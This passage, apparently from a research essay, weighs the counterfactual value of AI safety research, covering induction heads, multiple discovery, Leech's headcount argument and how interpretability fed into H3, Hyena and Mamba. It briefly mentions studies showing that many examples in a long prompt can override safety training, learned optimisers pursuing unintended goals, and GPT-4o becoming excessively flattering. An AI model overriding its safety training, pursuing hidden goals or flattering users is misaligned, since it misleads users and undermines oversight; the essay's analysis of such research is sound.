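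The evidence in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) points the other way. The researchers took six pairs of opposed perspectives and trained models towards each side in separate runs. At first a prompt could steer the models to either side, but steering them back became harder as the one-sided training continued. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, so they evidently hadn't lost that perspective yet, but this ability also declined with further training. The experiment doesn't refute the idea that training lowers only the prior, because a falling prior could explain much of this if the prompts were too short to overcome it. It does show that what a prompt can bring back depends on how much training came before, which agrees with Arora and colleagues' results in small models.

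### Whether someone else would have asked

There is a strong case that someone else would have discovered the basic effect anyway. Arora and colleagues cite an October 2023 paper by Zeming Wei and colleagues on overriding a model's training with only a few examples, and a February 2024 paper by Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues titled *In-context learning can re-learn forbidden tasks*. Anil and colleagues acknowledged that others had studied short versions and thought it likely that someone would soon discover the long version independently. Anthropic had a reason to say so, because it was defending its decision to publish, but the prediction was safe because context windows were growing so fast.

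These earlier papers suggest that the field didn't need Anthropic in particular. They are weaker evidence that academics would have asked the question for ordinary scientific reasons, because they too were about getting round training meant to prevent a behaviour. The field may still have needed people who worried about safety.

The work of Agarwal and colleagues is a better test of whether other researchers would have asked the safety question. They had longer prompts than Anthropic used and a model that could process them, and they studied how examples override earlier learning. But they asked about associations left over from pretraining and whether long prompts could replace fine-tuning, not whether training meant to remove a behaviour had really removed it. Liu, Boullé and colleagues had a power law and used it to pursue questions in physics. Two groups can't prove what everyone else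 would have done, but their work is about the closest example on record of the same research without the safety question.

Both safety researchers and researchers interested mainly in performance have since taken up the question. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), a safety paper, makes durability one of three standards for judging whether training has removed a behaviour. It tests this by measuring how much of the behaviour returns when the model is trained again, either on data like those that first produced it or on unrelated reasoning problems. On the performance side, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) examines whether later training makes existing behaviours more likely or gives a model new ones. This work grew out of a debate about supervised and reinforcement learning, so academics might eventually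 have reached the safety question through that debate. But the debate is about what training can add, and someone who mainly wants a more capable model has less reason to check whether an unwanted behaviour is really gone.

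## How much earlier the results came, and who made use of them

How much time safety research saved depends on when someone else would have published the same results. For most of the main results, someone else did publish something close, so the difference between the publication dates gives a rough estimate. In the table, a minus sign means that the similar independent result came first.

| Result | First published | Nearest independent equivalent | Gap in months |
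|---|---|---|---|
| A network may develop a learning procedure that nobody intended (Hubinger and colleagues) | June 2019 | *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, May 2019 | −1 |
| Such a network may pursue a goal of its own (Hubinger and colleagues) | June 2019 | None found | |
| Few-shot learning as Bayesian inference (Xie and colleagues) | November 2021 | Mikulik and colleagues, 2020, for trained agents | About −12 |
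| The induction circuit (Elhage and colleagues) | December 2021 | None found | |
| Induction heads and the fall in loss (Olsson and colleagues) | March 2022 | None found | |
| In-context learning as gradient descent (Akyürek and colleagues) | November 2022 | Von Oswald and colleagues, December 2022 | Under 1 |
| Function vectors (Todd and colleagues) | October 2023 | Hendel and colleagues, October 2023 | 0 |
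| Examples can override safety training (Anil and colleagues) | April 2024 | Xhonneux and colleagues, February 2024, with short prompts | −2 |
| A power law for long prompts (Anil and colleagues) | April 2024 | Liu, Boullé and colleagues, February 2024, for physical systems | −2 |

Each of the academic results had a near equivalent from other researchers. Work on task vectors, for example, came out in the same month as Todd and colleagues' paper, so readers would have had a similar result without it. Anthropic's results on long prompts also had near equivalents, though each covers only part of what Anthropic found. The worry about a learned optimiser's goals and the discovery of the induction head, both from safety research, have no near equivalent.

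Choosing a "nearest equivalent" involves some judgement. Mikulik and colleagues studied agents, not language models, so a strict reader could say that Xie and colleagues had no equivalent either. By the looser standard that counts Mikulik's work, academics had a precedent for induction heads. In 2016 Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues tested networks on associative recall, in which a network reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then has to answer "2" when it sees "a" again. An induction head does exactly this. So academics were testing for the ability five years before anyone found the parts of a transformer that provide it. But testing for an ability doesn't explain how it works, and nobody appears to have described the induction circuit independently, before Elhage and colleagues or since.

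The wait before December 2021 gives some idea of how long a rival would have taken. About 18 months had passed since GPT-3 gave everyone a reason to look. Suppose that rivals make a discovery at some constant but unknown rate, and that every rate seemed equally likely at the start. After s years without a discovery, the chance that another t years would pass without one is

s / (s + t)

With s = 1.5, there is a 50% chance that a rival would have taken at least another 18 months to appear, a 23% chance of at least five years and a 13% chance of at least ten. These figures are probably too high, because the rate wasn't constant. Far more people were studying language models in 2023 than in 2020, so a rival would have become more likely each year.

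### Multiple discovery

In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that several people normally make the same discovery independently, and that a discovery with only one discoverer needs a special explanation. One explanation is that scientists usually drop a problem when they read that someone else has solved it, so the record shows one discoverer where there would have been two.

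Merton and Elinor Barber had collected 264 cases of multiple discovery. Two years later, the historian Derek de Solla Price compared their list with a model of pure chance, in which 1,000 people reach blindly for 1,000 apples. On average one person reaches for each apple, but several reach for some and nobody reaches for others. The number of hands per apple follows a Poisson distribution.

| Number of discoverers | Price's model, per 1,000 discoveries | Merton and Barber's list |
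|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unobservable |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The fit is good for pairs, triplets and quadruplets, and poor for the few discoveries that many people made. The psychologist Dean Simonton later found that the same kind of distribution fitted larger collections.

Price's model suggests a different conclusion from Merton's. If the average number of discoverers is μ and people work independently, then the chance that nobody else would have made a given discovery is

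e^(−μ)

which is 37% when μ = 1. Many discoveries with a single discoverer would then be real singletons. For a popular topic with μ = 3, the chance falls to 5%. By late 2022 the theory of in-context learning was clearly a popular topic, with three groups publishing the link to gradient descent within weeks of one another. Reverse-engineering language models in 2021 was not, since Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable project.

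After Anthropic described induction heads in December 2021, anyone who might have found them independently in 2022 or 2023 could read about them instead. A graduate student with half the idea would have cited Anthropic and moved on to something else, as researchers did in the Redwood replication and the later theoretical papers. The lack of an independent discovery after that date is therefore very weak evidence that none would have happened without Anthropic's publication.

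The absence of a rival paper is somewhat better evidence about teams that were already close. In *Scooped!*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races in structural biology, using a public database that shows which teams had nearly finished when a rival published first. The teams that were beaten were only slightly less likely to publish, but their papers received about a fifth fewer citations. If machine learning works the same way, a team that had almost finished mapping the induction circuit in December 2021 would probably have published in 2022. Nobody did, which suggests that Anthropic was more than a few months ahead. We can infer almost nothing from this about teams that would have started later.

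### Putting a value on time and on new questions

A funder needs to weigh the chance that nobody else would have asked a question against the time gained if somebody would have. A simple formula combines them:

added value = pV + (1 − p)vT

p is the chance that nobody else would have asked the question, V is the full value of the answer, v is the value of having it one year sooner, and T is the number of years gained. The table below sets V = 10 and v = 1, and all its numbers are illustrative.

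| Kind of contribution | p | T | pV | (1 − p)vT | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual question that others would have reached soon, if at all | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Mechanism that others would almost certainly have found, but later | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The unusual question has a higher added value even though working on it saved only a third as much time. With these numbers, raising p by one percentage point adds about as much value as getting the result six weeks earlier. So people who argue about whether academics would have found something in six months or eighteen can easily overlook p, even when it matters most.

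Nobody can estimate p well. In Price's model, p = 0.2 corresponds to an average of 1.6 discoverers and p = 0.05 to an average of 3. One topic's history isn't enough to tell whether it would have attracted 1.6 or 3 discoverers, yet the choice changes pV by a factor of four.

The formula also favours unusual questions by giving both rows the same V. Sometimes nobody else asks a question because it isn't worth asking. The case for studying the goals of learned optimisers depends on what such systems might do in future, since the work on in-context learning hasn't yet found one with a goal its developers didn't want. A mechanism such as the induction head is more certainly valuable, because other people have already used it. And v can be negative if the main users of the extra time are people the safety researchers didn't want to help.

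### Leech's headcount

Some people doubt that p is ever large, because academia is so big. The AI researcher Gavin Leech made a careful version of this argument in 2020. He compared academics with the people who worked on AI safety through effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. The movement supplied much of AI safety's early staff and money.

Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 university computer scientists were working on AI. In the safety movement, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of whom he knew to be working full-time, and a review of the year's safety research covered about 110 people. He counted safety researchers at universities as part of the safety movement to avoid counting them twice.

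Most academics weren't trying to make advanced AI safe, so he multiplied their number by the share of their work that might help anyway:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make present systems safe. CS is the part of capability research that also helps with present safety. SL is the part of present safety research that carries over to much more advanced systems. Research on making image classifiers robust, for example, counts as both capability and safety work, because a system that fails whenever its input is noisy is both unsafe and of little use.

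Finally, Leech assumed that this indirect work was worth 80% less per unit than direct work, but he still concluded that academia contributed on at least the same scale as the movement. On his assumptions, 500 academics equal 100 direct researchers, so academia would match the movement if only about half a percent of academics did relevant work.

Leech was confident that the academic contribution was substantial, but he was not confident in his exact numbers. His critics mostly disputed the discount. Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded Redwood Research, replied that aligning AI probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else won't help much with some of the core problems. He guessed that the movement did about 70% of the value-weighted work, which implies a discount well above 80%. Another commenter would not have been very surprised by a discount of 98%. At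 that discount, one in every 20 academics would have to be relevant, which is a much stronger claim.

Leech's own list partly supports the critics. He named nine useful academic contributions from two decades, which he had happened across, and then said that two pieces of safety work from 2019 alone seemed more significant. One was the research on mesa-optimisers.

In-context learning supports both sides of this argument. Large numbers of academics produced the Bayesian theory, the gradient-descent theories and function vectors, which are useful to people worried about AI risk whatever the academics' motives were. But they didn't study whether the learned algorithms had goals of their own. Headcount seems to be a good guide to how quickly academics will answer a question that already interests them, but a poor guide to whether they will take up one that doesn't. Leech left open how often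 scientists solve a problem without meaning to, and his estimate depends heavily on the answer.

### A test for faster language models

Shlegeris worried that academic work wouldn't help safety. The example of induction heads raises the possibility that safety research mostly helped people who wanted better language models.

Attention is expensive because the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by carrying a running summary of fixed size. At each position i,

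xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

where u is the input, x is the summary (or state), y is the output, and the model learns the matrices A to D. The cost grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. In 2022, however, these models were still noticeably worse than transformers at language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, set out to learn why. Most of them worked at Stanford, and their aims were speed and quality. They tested small models on associative recall and on a task they named after the induction head. In the second task, a special marker appears early in a random sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed the marker the first time. The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models, including two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, and a new one called H3.

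| Model | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

From the failures of the two older designs, Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked two abilities. They couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular token, and they couldn't compare tokens in different parts of a text. The H3 layer adds both:

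output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, like the queries, keys and values in attention. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying element by element. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and the layer has to produce "3" when "a" appears again.

1. The shift component moves its stored inputs along by one place, from [a, b, c] to [0, a, b]. At the position of "3", the layer therefore has information about the "a" before it.
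2. Multiplying by V lets the "3" through only if the token before it was "a".
3. The diagonal component stores the "3" for the rest of the text.
4. Multiplying by Q releases the "3" whenever the current token is "a".

This is essentially the induction circuit built from different parts, with the shift component in place of the previous-token head.

The improvement carried over to ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million parameters and measured their perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better). H3 scored 21.0, close to the transformer's 20.6 and well ahead of S4D (24.9) and Gated State Spaces (24.0). A hybrid of H3 with two ordinary attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6. At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid had slightly lower perplexity than a transformer of the same size on a large text collection (5.4 against 5.7). A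 hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

One result counts against the idea that the induction test was decisive. Gated State Spaces failed the test almost completely, but a hybrid of that design with two attention layers scored 19.8, nearly as well as the H3 hybrid. Two attention layers are enough to form an induction circuit, so they alone may have supplied the missing ability. If so, the test correctly showed what state space models lacked, but engineers could have fixed the problem by adding a little attention without knowing what it did.

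Even so, the H3 paper came out only nine months after the paper on induction heads in large models and used that work as a design specification. This is a clear case of researchers using a head start from a safety lab, though for a purpose other than safety.

### From H3 to Mamba

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 two months later. Their layer alternates multiplication with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over all earlier positions:

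zₜⁿ⁺¹ = xₜⁿ · (hⁿ ∗ zⁿ)ₜ

Each x is a version of the input, each h is a learned set of weights, and ∗ stands for convolution. H3 is the case with two rounds. The design was chosen using recall and induction tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", which were made harder with longer texts and larger vocabularies.

Poli and colleagues also cited the induction-head work as part of the growing evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do, which was a reason to think that something that needed less computation might replace it. Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity at 335 million parameters with 20% less total computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its layer ran 100 times faster than an optimised version of attention.

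Mamba, which became much better known, appeared in December 2023. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, traced the weakness of earlier state space models to their fixed matrices, which make the model treat every token in the same way. They let some of the matrices depend on the current token, so that the model can select what to remember. In the simplest case,

gₜ = σ(w · xₜ + b)

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

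where h is the state, x is the input, w and b are learned, and σ gives a number between 0 and 1. If the state is 5 and the next input is 9, then g = 0 leaves the state at 5, g = 1 replaces it with 9, and g = 0.25 gives 6. A model can therefore ignore filler and hold on to a name for as long as it needs to.

Gu and Dao said they built this mechanism on intuition from two tasks, the induction-head task and selective copying. In selective copying, a model has to repeat certain tokens and skip the ones in between. Adding selection to an older state space layer raised its accuracy on this task from 18.3% to 97.0%, while H3 reached 57.0% and Hyena 30.1%. The H3 and Hyena papers had credited multiplication between signals with making their layers sensitive to content, but Gu and Dao found this explanation insufficient because such multiplication doesn't act along the sequence.

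Two-layer models trained on the induction-head task with sequences of 256 tokens were then tested on longer ones. Mamba still answered perfectly at about a million tokens, 4,000 times the training length. No other method worked beyond twice the training length, although memory limits stopped the tests of attention at 16,384 tokens. On a set of standard tests using real language, Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3%, against 59.1% for a Pythia transformer of the same size, 61.7% for a Pythia transformer with 6.9 billion parameters and 58.0% for an H3 hybrid.

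By 2025, AI21 Labs, IBM and Nvidia had all released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the architecture of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain anything similar. The induction-head task has also become a standard test for new designs. *Geometric SSM* (2025), which proposes an alternative to Mamba's selection mechanism, uses the task and adds a version in which the cue is several tokens long. That version is hard for Mamba's mechanism, which bases each selection only on the current token.

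The citations may overstate how much of this depended on Anthropic. Academics had used associative recall since 2016, and the two older state space designs already fell well short of attention on that task. Selective copying comes from a separate line of academic work on memory, and Gu and Dao point out that their mechanism generalises the gates in older recurrent networks. Engineers were already trying to make state space models work for language, as with Gated State Spaces. The induction-head task showed the problem more starkly, with a score of 6.8% compared with 78.0% on associative recall, and that probably saved some time. Mamba would probably have been developed eventually without it.

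### Whether the work mainly helped capabilities

H3 alarmed some safety researchers, who had worried for years that interpretability would help people build more powerful systems. They argued that anyone can use a published finding, that far more people work on making models capable than on making them safe, and that capability is the easier problem. Even a finding equally useful for both would therefore mostly speed up capabilities. One critic added that the papers using interpretability to improve capabilities all seemed to rely on Anthropic's work on transformer circuits. The same critic could think of only one new safety method that interpretability had produced, a form of activation steering.

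Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* partly because of concern about H3. They recommended publishing most work widely, but initially sharing work with high potential to advance capabilities only with a few trusted people and organisations.

Chan nevertheless thought H3 itself should change few minds. Other researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, he wrote, and as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models or kept working in larger models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fail in the same way, though attention is among the exceptions. He did not conclude that everyone should publish everything, because so few advances last that a long run of harmless cases is little evidence about the next one, which could have a very large effect.

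His claim about the record looks weaker now, because he made it before Mamba came out and companies put Mamba layers into their models. But it isn't clearly wrong, since those models are not known to be the best ones, and Mamba took a test from the work on induction heads, not the idea of selection.

Neel Nanda, who had co-written both induction-head papers, thought that interpretability was still reasonably far from being dangerous. He cared more about building a thriving academic field, which he argued barriers to sharing work would badly damage. He also thought it would be good for safety if people who would otherwise have worked on capabilities moved into interpretability. Another participant in the debate about H3 responded to the complaint that the field had produced few safety methods. This participant said that most of its researchers wanted a deep understanding of how models work,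 rather than a fix for a specific problem in present models, and that critics should judge them on whether that understanding was achievable and useful. This is a fair answer about aims, but it doesn't address the critics' point about timing, since engineers can use a partial understanding long before safety researchers have a complete one.

Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI, went further than Chan. He didn't think interpretability had led to any major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway, though he expected it to become useful for capabilities as it improved. He also expected most replacements for attention that use less compute to disappoint, and warned against relying mainly on the paper that introduces a technique for evidence that it works. That warning applies to the H3 and Hyena results, which came from the people who designed the layers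 and involved fairly small models.

A critic objected that the influence might be diffuse. The critic argued that Chris Olah's explanations shaped how many researchers think about neural networks, as a good textbook does, and that nobody would expect to trace a textbook's effect to a particular model. Gao doubted that the most important intuitions came from interpretability but agreed that such an effect would be very hard to attribute, and neither side has a way to measure it.

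Supporters of interpretability sometimes cite the same example as a success. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford, who calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas, answers the complaint that it never improves models by saying that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, including H3. He says he still has no success story for safety. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which at one point became extremely flattering towards users. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and instructions, without identifying any circuit. Potts remains optimistic about the long run, but by his account induction heads helped people build better models before interpretability had clearly helped make models safer.

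The case for crediting Anthropic with discovering induction heads and the objection that its work advanced capabilities both depend on how much later academics would have made the discovery. If they would have made it 18 months later, Anthropic's work brought forward both the scientific benefit and any harm from faster model development by at most about that much. It is therefore inconsistent to argue that others would have found the mechanism anyway when judging Anthropic's effect on H3 but not when judging its scientific contribution, or the reverse.

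Harm of this kind reduces v in the formula. If the harm from a year's faster progress in capabilities equals the benefit of understanding a year earlier, v is zero and the mechanism's added value falls from 1.9 to 0.5, even if V stays at 10. The unusual question's added value falls only from 2.4 to 2.0. That question would also be less likely to cause such harm if, like the question about a model's hidden goals, it offers little to someone who wants a faster language model.
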